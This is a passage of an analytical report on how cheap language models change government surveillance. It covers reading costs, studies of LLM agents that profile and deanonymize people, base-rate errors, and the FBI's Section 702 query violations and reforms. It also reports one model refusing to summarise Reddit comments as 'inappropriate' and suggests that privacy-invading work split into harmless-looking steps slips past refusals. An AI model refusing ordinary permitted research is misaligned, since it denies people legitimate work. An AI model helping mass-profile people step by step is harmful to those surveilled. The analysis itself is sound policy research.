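Recorded speech is also cheap to process. Google Cloud counts audio at 25 tokens a second, so an hour of phone calls comes to 90,000 tokens. Processing them with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would cost 4.5 cents, while paying an agent to listen for the hour would cost $50.

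An agency relying on human readers would have chosen whose files to read rather than spend $1.25 billion on reading them all. With $1 million, it could pay people to read 8,000 files, so analysts would need some reason to open each one. The same budget would pay for GPT-6 Luna to read about 190 million files, enough to cover more than half the population of the United States.

How much a refusal protects people therefore depends heavily on what the agency does next. If the agency had to return to using human readers, the refusal would restore nearly all of the old protection. If it only had to switch from the cheapest model in the table to the most expensive, it would pay about $4 million more, which is not much for a large federal agency.

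### How fast the price is falling

The $50,000 figure is recent. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, an earlier model in the same line. According to a post on the company's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, input fell from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens and output from $6.00 to $1.20. Reading the ten million files once would have cost $530,000 before the cut and $106,000 after it. By late November, GPT-6 Luna had halved that cost.

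In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. For instance, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 a question less than 18 months later. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and about fivefold a year two years later.

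*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Sorting through a stranger's messages also has little in common with solving a chess puzzle or answering a physics question, so the 13-fold figure is only a rough guide to what surveillance will cost.

If it did apply, the $4.2 million reading by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost around $320,000 after one year, at the same quality. Under Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb, there would then be a new violation almost every year. The rule seems better suited to the one-time switch from human readers to machines than to a price that keeps falling.

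### What models have found out about people

A model that reads files cheaply is of little use to an agency unless it can extract information from them. Researchers have tested this ability mainly on public text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from people's writing with high accuracy.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", mentions buying something in size 34D, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer from these details that the blogger is a woman aged 45 to 50 in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns, although she never stated her sex, age or city.

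Chen and colleagues also built an agent that starts with a person's name and employer or university and assembles a profile from public web pages. They report that the agent took less than ten minutes and $3 per person, that more than 90% of the facts were accurate, and that it did better than human analysts. Much of the design handles noisy pages and contradictory sources.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* measured the reverse task, finding the name behind a profile. The main test of its web-searching agent used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. With names and links removed, the agent identified 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and it mostly gave no name for the rest. Its recall (the share of all the people that it correctly identified) was 67%, and its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90%.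 The researchers stress that the models mostly use clues a skilled person would also notice, but they estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work, while each attempt by the agent cost between $1 and $4.

In another experiment, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. At a precision of 99%, an older statistical method that compared details such as employers and cities found 0.1% of the matches, while the method using language models found 45.1%. Increasing the pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 reduced recall only from 68% to 55%, at a precision of 90%. The researchers project 27% for a pool of 100 million, though this extrapolates far beyond their data.

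People are easier to identify when there is more text about them. Researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two profiles per user and tried to match them again. They matched 3% of users whose profiles had only one film in common, but 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. An agency probably has much more information about a person than a few comments about films.

These results probably overstate how often the method would work against people trying to hide. The Hacker News members had openly linked their accounts, so they may have been careless about what else they revealed. The same paper mentions a study of anonymised court decisions in which even the best models struggled to identify the people involved.

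The agents also cost far more than simple reading. At $1 to $4 a person, investigating ten million people would cost $10 million to $40 million, so an agency would probably have a cheap model read everything and use agents only on the people the model flagged.

Refusals had little effect on these experiments. In one, a model declined to summarise the comments of 83 Reddit users because the content was inappropriate, a reason unrelated to identifying anyone. The researchers doubt that providers could block such work, because each step (summarising, searching and ranking) looks harmless.

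### A hundred targets among ten million people

Finding a rare kind of person is much harder than describing a given one. Suppose that 100 of the ten million people are planning an attack. A model reads every file, flags 90% of the planners, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 planners, misses ten, and wrongly flags about 100,000 other people. About one in 1,100 of the people it flags is planning an attack.

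Because the base rate, the share of real targets in the population, is only one in 100,000 here, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are people to find. The rates in this example are also generous, since nobody has shown that a model can detect 90% of attackers from their messages.

The agency then has to check the list. Having people read each flagged file in full would take about 250,000 hours and cost $12.5 million. That is nearly 240 times the cost of producing the list with GPT-6 Luna, but only a hundredth of the cost of having people read everything. Checks outside the files cost far more. Following each flagged person with five cars for one day would cost about $660 million at Bankston and Soltani's prices.

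False alarms can come from the data, as when two people share a phone or a broker has merged the records of two men with the same name. The model may also mistake a joke for a plan or invent a detail. At 90% accuracy, a profile with fifty claims has about five false ones, and the analyst can't tell from the profile which they are. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test from November 2026 in which six models, among them GPT-6.2 Astra, tried tasks from the group's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The tasks did not involve surveillance, but the result suggests that somebody should still check what a model produces.

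### Whether a second reading helps

Since reading is cheap, an agency could have a model read the flagged files again. GPT-6.2 Astra could read all 100,000 for about $42,000. If the second reading had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the earlier ones, 81 planners and about 1,000 innocent people would still be flagged. A third reading on the same assumptions would leave 73 planners and about ten innocent people, which would largely solve the base-rate problem.

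However, the mistakes are probably related, because every reading uses the same file. A novelist's research on explosives looks just as alarming the second time. If half of the false alarms come from files like that, about 50,000 innocent people stay on the list however often the model reads their files. A better model would clear some of them. Clearing the others would require information that their files don't contain, which gives the agency a reason to collect more data about people it has wrongly flagged.

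There is good evidence that second passes help with identification. In the LinkedIn experiment, a quick similarity search found 4.4% of the matches at 99% precision. Recall rose to 45.1% after models compared the best hundred candidates and checked the winner. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* also estimates that its method would keep 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, if it answered only when very confident. Recall would then fall to about 9%.

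The experiment was too small to confirm that last estimate. To reach that precision, the method could wrongly match only about one in a million of the people who have no true match. The experiment included about 5,000 such people, so it must have recorded no false matches among them at that level of confidence. But a sample of that size can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from, say, one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, false matches would outnumber true ones by about eleven to one.

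Even if the low rate is correct, an agency searching for planners with the same rates would find nine of the 100 and wrongly flag about ten people. Analysts could easily check a list that short, but it would leave out 91 planners.

The researchers could also choose a confidence level because they knew the right answers. An agency looking for future attackers has few confirmed cases to test against, and it rarely learns whom it missed. Its records may be enough to establish whether two accounts belong to the same person, but they may contain no information about what somebody will do next month.

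### Why errors do not make it harmless

An agency may act on a list without checking it properly. Automated number-plate readers, which are much simpler than language models, already show what can happen. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026), an opinion piece, describes how police in Arkansas held a young couple at gunpoint, with their baby in the car, after a reader wrongly flagged the car as stolen. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* reports that a man reached a $35,000 settlement with the officer who arrested him, and it blames the arrest on Flock Safety, a company whose system scans twenty billion vehicles a month. If one scan in a million led to a false alert, there would be 20,000 false alerts a month.

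The base-rate problem also shrinks when the target is common. Suppose the agency wants to find opponents of the government, who make up one million of the ten million people. With the same error rates, the model correctly flags 900,000 of them and wrongly flags 90,000 others, so about 91% of the list is right. A model that is poor at finding terrorists because they are rare could therefore still be used to sort a population by politics or religion. A government that wanted to intimidate its opponents might tolerate wrongly flagging 9% of the people on its list.

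It also does not protect a person whom an official already has in mind. The Washington Examiner piece says that officers have used plate readers to stalk former partners. A low base rate does not hinder such a search, because the officer already knows the target, and a language model could summarize the former partner's file for about half a cent.

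## FBI searches of Section 702 data: how rules on use were broken and repaired

An official who already has a name can look it up without a language model. FBI staff were searching a store of intercepted messages for Americans' names long before such models existed, under a rule limiting when they could do so. They broke the rule on a very large scale between about 2016 and 2021, and seem to have mostly followed it since. Officials documented both periods in unusual detail, so their records are probably the best evidence on what makes an agency obey a limit on data it already holds.

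The fullest official account of the searches is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Congress ordered the review from the Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General, which investigates the department's agencies, including the FBI.

### The query standard

The FBI may receive unprocessed messages collected under Section 702 only for foreign targets who are relevant to an open, full national security investigation. In 2025 those were about 3% of all targets, which is still more than 10,000 people. The FBI's data also includes messages from Americans who were in touch with them.

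Every search of this store must meet three conditions, together called the query standard. Its purpose must be to retrieve foreign intelligence. It must be reasonably designed, so that it doesn't retrieve other material unnecessarily. And it must be justified by specific facts that make it reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

If soldiers abroad find a terrorist's phone with an American's number in it, an agent who searches for that number has a legitimate purpose and a factual reason. An agent who searches for everyone arrested at a protest, in case one of them has foreign contacts, has no factual reason to search for any of them. A search for only a common surname would be too broad to meet the design condition. Even harmless searches can break the purpose condition, as one employee did 43 times by searching for junk mail to mark it as reviewed.

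For most of the program's history, the person running a search decided alone whether it met the standard. Lawyers in DOJ's National Security Division checked a sample of searches afterwards and had to report any violations to the FISC. In 2020 the Attorney General authorised the FBI to set up an internal audit office.

### What went wrong between 2016 and 2021

The division's audits found few problems in the early years. Starting in about 2016, the number of violations rose, and the lawyers traced many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. In March 2017, according to a later FISC opinion, the FBI ran searches on more than 70,000 phone numbers, e-mail addresses and similar identifiers belonging to people with access to FBI buildings and systems. The FBI's general counsel's office had advised against running the searches without approval from lawyers.

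In October 2018 the FISC ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The judge cited the large number of unjustified searches about Americans and the lack of written reasons for them. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required their staff to write down why a search about an American was likely to find foreign intelligence, but the FBI did not.

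The government appealed. In July 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISC, upheld the ruling on a narrower point without deciding the constitutional question. A 2018 statute required a record of every search term that identified an American, but the FBI had planned to log all its searches without marking which ones used such terms. The FBI then changed its procedures to require a written justification for each U.S.-person query, and the FISC approved them in September 2019.

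The violations continued. Goitein (2026), in *Review and Reform*, her testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee for the Brennan Center, lists many of them from court opinions and official reports:

- In 2020, agents ran 141 searches for people who had protested the police killing of George Floyd. They had no information linking the protesters to anything in the Section 702 data.
- Agents ran thousands of searches connected with the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021, looking for foreign ties without evidence of any.
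- One batch search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.
- Others concerned members of Congress, journalists, a local political party, and two men whom a witness described as "Middle Eastern" and had seen loading boxes labelled "Drano" into a vehicle.
- Agents also searched for people who came to report crimes, people who came to do repairs at the FBI, and in some cases their own colleagues and relatives.

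In March 2022 the government told the FISC about more than 278,000 improper searches. The figure became public in May 2023, when officials released the court's opinion. The total covers searches of all unprocessed data the FBI had obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so some may have involved data collected with individual court orders.

### How so many searches broke the rule

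Some of the people who broke the rule did not know they were searching Section 702 data. The FBI's system for searching many of its databases at once included that data unless the user opted out. The designers chose this default so that nobody would miss a threat. As a result, an agent running a routine check on a visitor also searched intercepted messages, even though the check could not meet the standard for searching them.

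Other agents knew what they were searching but misunderstood the standard. For instance, they would search for people they were vetting to see whether anything bad came up, with no reason to expect that it would for any particular person. In 2021 the FISC called the FBI's interpretation of the standard "unreasonably lenient", so better training in that interpretation would not have helped much.

A tool for batch jobs multiplied these mistakes by letting a user run many search terms at once with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, auditors traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021.

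The written justifications that the FBI introduced in 2019 were weak because users could pick one from a menu. The system hid message contents until the user chose an entry, such as "subject of a predicated investigation" (one that agents have formally opened on a factual basis). The FISC doubted that a menu choice was the statement of facts that the procedures required. Some users also found ways to see the contents without giving a justification.

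The audits came too late and covered too little to prevent these violations. DOJ lawyers usually examined about 90 days of searches at each office they visited, and they visited some small offices only once every four years. The FISC noted in its 2018 ruling that the lawyers might have missed many more violations. In 2021 the lawyers also found more than 60,000 searches that users had mislabelled, over 90% of which were about Americans but not labelled as such.

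### A court order that the FBI never sought

Congress had tried a much stricter rule for searches about Americans that were meant only to find evidence of a crime and belonged to a formally opened criminal investigation unrelated to national security. From 2018 the FBI needed a FISC order, based on probable cause, before reading the results.

Using ODNI's annual reports, Goitein counts at least 100 occasions between 2018 and 2024 when the FBI needed a court order. It never obtained one. The figure is approximate because the early reports used a slightly wider category, but it may well be too low because a single report to the court sometimes covered several searches. In 2021 the FBI reported that in three months it had run no searches about Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, which the FISC said "strains credulity".

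The software was again partly to blame. Its results page automatically displayed about 100 characters of text around each match, so users saw part of a message before deciding to read it. This made it hard to follow a rule that required a judge's permission to read the contents. It does not excuse all the violations, though, because some users went on to open the full messages.

In April 2024 Congress replaced this requirement with a ban on searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for evidence that the government has to preserve or hand over in court cases. Goitein calculates that, of about 57,000 searches about Americans in 2023, the ban would have stopped the FBI from reading the results of only four. Use of the exceptions has also grown. The FBI ran 114 crime-only searches in 2024 and 1,081 in 2025, although the later figure may count some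 terms more than once. The FBI said it had more evidence to disclose to defendants in 2025.

### The repairs

In June and August 2021, on orders from DOJ's leadership, the FBI changed the default in its two main systems so that searches excluded Section 702 data unless users chose to include it. From June, a lawyer also had to approve any batch job that would run 100 or more searches. That autumn, the FBI replaced the menu of justifications with a blank box in which users had to write out the facts supporting the search. In September 2023, it required users to fill in the box before running the search, to stop them from bypassing it, and required a lawyer's approval for every batch job.

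Other changes depended more on people. DOJ issued detailed guidance with worked examples in November 2021, and annual training became compulsory in 2022. From March 2022, the FBI's deputy director had to personally approve searches about politicians and journalists. In 2023, the bureau adopted escalating penalties for negligent searches, starting with retraining and loss of access.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024, which renewed Section 702 for two years, wrote most of these measures into law and added two major ones. FBI staff must get approval from a supervisor or attorney before every U.S.-person query, except in an emergency, and DOJ must audit every such query within 180 days. The FBI chose to use only attorneys for approval. An official summary, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026), incorrectly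 lists this as a requirement of the act.

The table gives the number of U.S.-person queries in each year to the end of November. It uses ODNI's figures, as reproduced by the inspector general for 2020 and 2021 and by the official fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026) for later years.

| Year | U.S.-person queries | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Internal audit office |
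| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyers approve large batch jobs; written justifications replace the menu |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Annual training; senior approval for sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers approve all batch jobs; justification comes before the search; penalties |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers approve every U.S.-person query; DOJ audits every one |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

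These are counts of distinct search terms, so a name that agents searched ten times counts once. ODNI originally reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, before it removed duplicates. Goitein prefers the full count, which was 204,090 in 2022, because each repeated search is another intrusion.

### Which repairs worked

In 2019, the FBI issued new guidance, trained its staff and added the menu of justifications, but violations remained widespread for two more years. After it changed the default in 2021, its searches about Americans fell by 93%, from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second. These figures, which include duplicates, come from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

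That drop exaggerates the effect. Nearly all the searches in the first half of the year came from a few enormous batch jobs by one user looking for potential American victims of a Russian cyber operation, according to a footnote by the board's staff. The approval rule for batch jobs also began in June. A fairer comparison leaves out 2021, and the 2022 total was still 86% below the 2020 total. The FISC compared two three-month periods in 2021 and could see no explanation for the decline other than the new default.

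Searches also met the query standard more often. FBI auditors found that 82% of a sample from the year to March 2021 met it, compared with 96% of a smaller sample from July 2021 to March 2022. In DOJ's reviews, the share of searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year after the 2024 act.

The cause of this second improvement is harder to identify, because clearer guidance and compulsory training arrived at about the same time as the new software. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to measure each reform's effect separately, though it credited the change of default with a "major impact". The evidence on batch jobs is more direct. Between September 2023, when lawyers began approving all of them, and the inspector general's report, DOJ found only two searches in batch jobs that failed the standard.

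Searches later fell by more than 90%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, and there is no agreed explanation. FBI and DOJ staff suggested that people found the approval form a burden, were tired of audits, and feared punishment. Some FBI employees talked about "FISA jail", although the bureau had found negligence in only six of more than 800 cases it had decided by November 2024. Several witnesses worried that agents were now skipping searches they ought to run. DOJ told the board's staff that some agents may instead be reading through stored messages by hand, which is slow and avoids the rules on searching.

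Goitein does not believe the act alone could have caused such a steep fall, since most of its provisions were already FBI policy. She points out that the 2024 count omits searches made with a filtering tool whose use the FBI did not log. Those searches could account for part of the fall, but nobody can now say how much.

### What the 98.9% figure measures

The official fact sheet gives the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9%. This rate covers only searches that the FBI labelled as U.S.-person queries and DOJ then reviewed. It excludes searches about foreigners, and searches about Americans that a user mislabelled or the system did not record.

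The inspector general's figures for the year to April 2025 are slightly lower and much more informative. DOJ found violations in 127 of 9,089 searches, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of the 127 searches, 59 met the query standard but broke a procedural rule, usually because nobody had approved them. Another 37 contained typing errors, which count as violations because an agent has no reason to search for a misspelt name. In 13 cases the user left out a limit, such as restricting the search to one kind of case. In the remaining 18, about one in 500 of all the searches, the agent did not have enough facts to meet the query standard.

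This record is very different from the one in 2021. But the inspector general relied on DOJ's judgments about individual searches and examined only one year. DOJ also reviewed 10,667 searches at selected offices that users had labelled as being about foreigners, and found that 64 were about Americans. At that rate, about 600 of every 100,000 searches with the foreign label would be wrongly labelled searches about Americans, and most of them would have gone ahead without a lawyer's approval.

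The board's 2026 report is also broadly favourable, but it has less authority than the board's earlier ones. The staff wrote it when Beth Williams was the only member left, which was too few for the board to vote. In 2023, Williams had disagreed with the majority's recommendation that the FISC approve searches about Americans. According to the report, sensitive searches, a category that includes politicians, journalists and religious leaders, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the rise to operational need and to staff becoming more familiar with the rules, but had not formally studied it.

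Some of the oversight has weakened since the reforms. In spring 2025 the FBI moved its internal audit office, which had never been fully staffed, into another division and abolished the post of assistant director that had led it. Under the 2024 act as Congress wrote it, DOJ's duty to audit every search about an American also ended by 20 April 2026. The inspector general recommended that DOJ keep auditing all of these searches, and the FBI agreed to cooperate. But the FBI declined to record the sensitive searches that its deputy director refuses to approve, so outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

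### Goitein and Klein on the same record

Adam Klein, a former chairman of the privacy board, testified at the same hearing as Goitein in January 2026. In *Review and Reform*, Klein (2026) maintains that there has been no documented case of intentional abuse in nearly two decades. He considers the improper searches unintentional and the reforms successful. Goitein thinks the searches for protesters and donors recall the political surveillance of J. Edgar Hoover's FBI, and that the lower numbers are impressive only because the earlier ones were so bad.

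They agree on most of the facts. Klein is probably right that many violations were accidents, given how the software worked. But his claim about intent is hard to test, because for years the FBI did not record why its staff ran a search. Some cases also look deliberate. After the reforms began, one employee labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a justification. The search met the query standard, and the FBI classed the conduct as negligent, which suggests the count of intentional abuses depends a good deal on who classifies them.

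Klein's best argument is that a warrant requirement would rule out the most useful searches, which come early, when an agent seldom has probable cause. Before Nidal Hasan, an army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, the government had collected his e-mails to the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki. A commission later criticised investigators for failing to search the database that held them. Klein also cites a search about an American that revealed contact with a foreign terrorist group and helped the FBI stop an attack within weeks.

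He adds that many of the remaining searches concern victims of hacking or espionage, whom the FBI wants to warn. The official fact sheet lists 786 searches about victims and 3,934 about targets or subjects of investigations, so protecting victims accounts for a fairly small share.

Goitein replies, in effect, that the usefulness of a search has never been enough to excuse the government from getting a warrant. That is correct in ordinary criminal law, but judges disagree about whether the same principle applies to messages the government already holds.

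### Whether searching stored messages requires a warrant

In 2011 federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident living in Brooklyn, on terrorism charges. He learned only after pleading guilty that some of the evidence came from Section 702. In United States v. Hasbajrami (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that the collection was generally lawful. But it thought searching the stored messages for information about a particular person might need its own justification under the Fourth Amendment, so it sent the case back to the trial court to establish the facts.

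In December 2024 the trial judge ruled that the searches in the case had been unconstitutional. She reasoned that the government could not avoid the warrant requirement just because it already had the messages. She also recognised a broad exception for foreign intelligence, which narrows the ruling, and she let the prosecution keep its evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

The FISC has held that agents may search Section 702 data for information about Americans without individual warrants. It considers whether the program's procedures are reasonable as a whole, including the rules on how long agencies keep data and who may search it. On this view, rules on use are part of what makes the collection constitutional. The court could therefore find in 2018 that the FBI's practice violated the Fourth Amendment and then approve better procedures without requiring a warrant.

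Klein thinks the trial judge in Hasbajrami was wrong. The judge relied on Riley v. California (2014), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Klein objects that the phone belonged to the suspect, whereas the government created and owns the Section 702 database. Klein also argues that an analyst could lawfully have read any of the messages on the day they arrived, so it would be odd for the sender to regain a right to privacy afterwards.

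Goitein answers that courts often limit searches of lawfully held data. When agents copy a whole hard drive under a warrant, for example, they may look only for the evidence the warrant describes. She also disputes that analysts would have read the messages anyway. None of the agencies' procedures requires them to, and she estimates that the government now collects close to a billion communications a year under Section 702.

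Her second point seems the stronger one. Klein's argument depends on agencies having the power to read everything, but in practice none could use that power because they had far too few analysts. A language model could read every message as it arrived. Klein's premise would then describe what agencies do, and a court that accepted his argument would find even less reason to restrict later searches.

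### The lapse of Section 702 and the proposals for a warrant

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the certifications the FISC had already approved allow collection until March 2027. The search procedures approved with them should also continue to apply.

Searches could continue after collection ended. Under the current procedures, agencies can generally keep unreviewed messages for five years after a certification expires, and sometimes longer. If Congress never renewed Section 702, the FBI could still hold searchable messages in 2032. Ending collection would leave open what rules should govern the use of the remaining data.

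In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. That year Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee proposed a compromise. Agents could have run a search without a court order but would have needed one to read the contents of any messages it found, with exceptions for emergencies and some other cases. Klein opposes any such requirement. He would prefer to make Section 702 permanent or, failing that, to adopt the eight-year extension that the Senate Judiciary Committee was considering in January 2026.

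The reforms have weakened the objection that a warrant requirement would overwhelm the courts. No court could have handled three million applications in a year, but 7,413 searches come to about 20 a day. The Durbin and Lee version would produce even fewer applications, because many searches find nothing. The reforms do not affect Klein's objection that agents lack probable cause early in an investigation. The number of searches could also rise again if searching became easier.

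### What this suggests for AI analysis

The FBI's experience supports the view that software settings can change behaviour more than written standards do. The number of searches about Americans fell by more than 99% from its peak, while the query standard stayed broadly the same. The evidence is weaker for the accuracy of searches, because training probably improved that too. Oversight from outside the FBI also helped to fix the settings. DOJ lawyers found the violations in samples of the FBI's records, the FISC criticised them repeatedly, and DOJ's leadership ordered the new default almost three years after the court's first ruling.

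An AI system for analysts could easily repeat the old mistakes. If an agency connects a model to all its databases, the model would search intercepted messages even when asked about a repairman, as the FBI's old system did. The model might also run hundreds of searches to answer one question about a group, which amounts to a batch job even if the analyst doesn't think of it as one. To apply the lesson of 2021, the agency would leave sensitive databases out of searches unless the analyst asks for them, and would require the model to get approval before searching for a long list of people.

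The FBI's software now reliably blocks a search if the user states that its only purpose is to find evidence of a crime. But it depends on the user's own account of the purpose, and usually of whether the person being searched for is an American. A model that refused improper searches would often depend on the same answers.

The controls are more durable than a supplier's restrictions in one respect, because Congress wrote the default and the approvals into law, so an agency's leaders cannot lawfully switch them off when they become inconvenient. But agents can read messages by hand instead, and Goitein warns that an agency facing tighter rules on Section 702 could turn to other surveillance powers or buy data from brokers.

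AI could also undo part of what these reforms achieved. The approval form and written justification required agents to spend some time and thought on each search, which restored a little of the practical protection that cheap computing had removed. In 2025 the FBI's audit office was preparing a "Query Assistant", a training tool that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, its developers were exploring whether machine learning could help users write their justifications. That might give reviewing lawyers clearer explanations, but it could also let an agent with no particular reason for a search get a plausible one in seconds, much as the old menu did.

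## When software does the looking: automated processing at the NSA and CIA

The written reasons, approvals and audits that improved the FBI's record are required only for analysis that legally counts as a query. This limit hardly mattered when people had to search intercepted messages to learn anything from them. But a language model can read every message before anyone runs a search, and the legal definition of a query determines how many of the rules apply to that reading.

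Under Section 702, a query means using one or more terms to retrieve the raw contents of messages, or details about them such as addresses and times. The definition depends on retrieval, and software that reads a million messages and stores its conclusions has not yet retrieved anything for anyone.

### The NSA's definition of processing

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its procedures so that "processing" raw Section 702 data does not count as a query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, quotes the definition, which covers any step necessary to make the data intelligible and any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" it. The definition excludes any action that "presents information for human inspection". It also excludes any action in which a machine "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation,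 intelligence analysis or prevention, even if no person looks at anything.

For example, software that tags a message as Persian is processing it. Showing the tagged message to an analyst goes beyond processing, and so does automatically putting the sender on a watch list. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* adds that analysts often could not run a query without some processing beforehand.

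The statute has no exception for processing, but in April 2023 the FISC held that the NSA could write one into its own procedures. The court reasoned that retrieval is the core of a query, and that everything from typing the search term to receiving the result is one action. Labelling and indexing make the data searchable but retrieve nothing. In the court's view, a privacy problem arises only when somebody discloses or uses information about an American.

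The court said that once software retrieves and analyses information, the rules apply whether a person or an algorithm inspects it. Its example of the danger was a program that adds an American to a no-fly list without human involvement. The exclusion for "affirmative use" matters because without it, an agency could have automated every step from message to punishment and classed it all as processing.

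The court also approved a classified NSA system that automatically creates smaller datasets from the full store. Analysts still had to run ordinary queries to see anything in them, and the smaller sets were less likely to contain information about Americans. The court thought this processing could even protect privacy in some cases. It found that the intrusion was slight compared with human review, and that the government's interest in foreign intelligence was strong enough to justify it under the Fourth Amendment.

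### The CIA's tool

In April 2024, the court considered a classified CIA system that mines and processes Section 702 data as soon as the agency receives it. An analyst who wants the system's results must opt in when submitting a query, and the system returns only information related to the query's terms. The CIA's procedures have no exception for processing, so the court could not rely on the NSA's definition. Instead, it extended the reasoning and held that the system was lawful because the system retrieves nothing without an analyst's properly justified query.

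The opt-in resembles the default the FBI adopted in 2021, but it protects less because the CIA's software has already processed the data when an analyst decides whether to use the results.

Descriptions of what the software does are mostly redacted. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* suggests that both agencies' systems probably resemble a search engine built with a language model. Such an engine turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the embeddings in an index. It turns a question into an embedding the same way and finds the documents whose embeddings are closest. A search for "explosives" could find a message about fertiliser and detonators that never uses the word. The comparison is reasonable, but it is an inference from the unredacted passages and older leaks.

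In its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (March 2025), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered the government to report promptly if the NSA stops requiring a human analyst to review Section 702 information before the agency sends it out. The government must also report any case in which the agency sends information out without that review.

### Where a language model would fit

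Because the agencies' tools are classified, the table shows how the definitions in the published rules would apply to a hypothetical NSA system.

| Step | Would it be a query? | Record that the query rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Index every message | No | None |
| Summarise every message and store the summaries | Probably not, until somebody opens one | None before then |
| Score and rank people | Probably not while the scores stay in the database; yes once an analyst sees the list or the system acts on it | None for stored scores; afterwards, a record of any search term that identifies an American |
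| Answer an analyst's question | Yes | A record and prior legal approval if the question identifies an American and searches message contents |
| Run further searches that the model writes | Probably yes | The same as for an analyst's question, provided the software logs the model's search terms |

Indexing is the easy case. The software organises data and nobody sees the result, which is close to the definition's own wording.

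A summary is harder to classify because it is new text about a person, and "label" doesn't describe it well. But the exclusion applies to a machine that both produces information and makes affirmative use of it. Nobody has used a stored summary that nobody has opened, so the NSA could reasonably call creating one processing. It would then have a summary of every stored conversation, including those with Americans, without having run a query.

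Suppose the model next scores everyone in the store on how likely they are to be helping a foreign government buy missile parts. While the scores stay in a database, they look like labels. Once an analyst sees the top fifty names, the system has presented information for human inspection, so this is a query. It would also be a query if the system used the scores to start collecting someone's messages automatically. The classification is less clear if the agency uses the scores only to decide which messages analysts read first, because this organises the data but also affects whom they investigate.

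The analyst's question is plainly a query, but the strictest rules might not apply to it. Every query must meet the query standard, including its requirement of a factual basis. Additional rules apply only if a search term identifies an American. At the NSA, an analyst who wants to search message contents with such a term must give a statement of facts and get approval from the general counsel's office. DOJ then reviews each U.S.-person query by the NSA, the CIA or the FBI. The question "who is helping this company get round the sanctions?" identifies no American. Even if everyone named in the answer were American, no lawyer would have to approve the search, and it would not appear among the U.S.-person queries that DOJ reviews.

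The model might also find an American's name in its first results and search for that name to complete its answer. By the court's reasoning, that search should count as a U.S.-person query, since software is using a term to retrieve information for an analyst. But the analyst could not have justified the search in advance, because they did not know the name.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has already questioned an automated search of this general kind. An NSA system searched Section 702 data using identifiers the agency had chosen for surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which governs most spying abroad. Nobody confirmed that each search met the query standard. The government argued that its policies under the order were narrow enough for the searches to comply anyway, and that suspending the feature would "significantly degrade" the NSA's reporting. The court did not think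 the evidence fully supported that conclusion and required a further report, including on whether the identifiers could belong to Americans.

### Searching with a filter

A dispute about much simpler software shows how easily an agency can run queries without counting them as queries. One FBI system had an "advanced filter function" that let a user pick a case file, or an account the government was targeting, from a drop-down menu. The tool listed the "participants" who had communicated with the target and could show how often each appeared. The user could then select a participant and read that person's communications.

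Selecting an American participant had much the same result as typing that person's e-mail address into a search box, though to the user it must have felt like sorting a spreadsheet. DOJ's overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). In February 2025 they told the FISC that selecting a participant did more than sort earlier results and was a query, with the participant's account as the search term.

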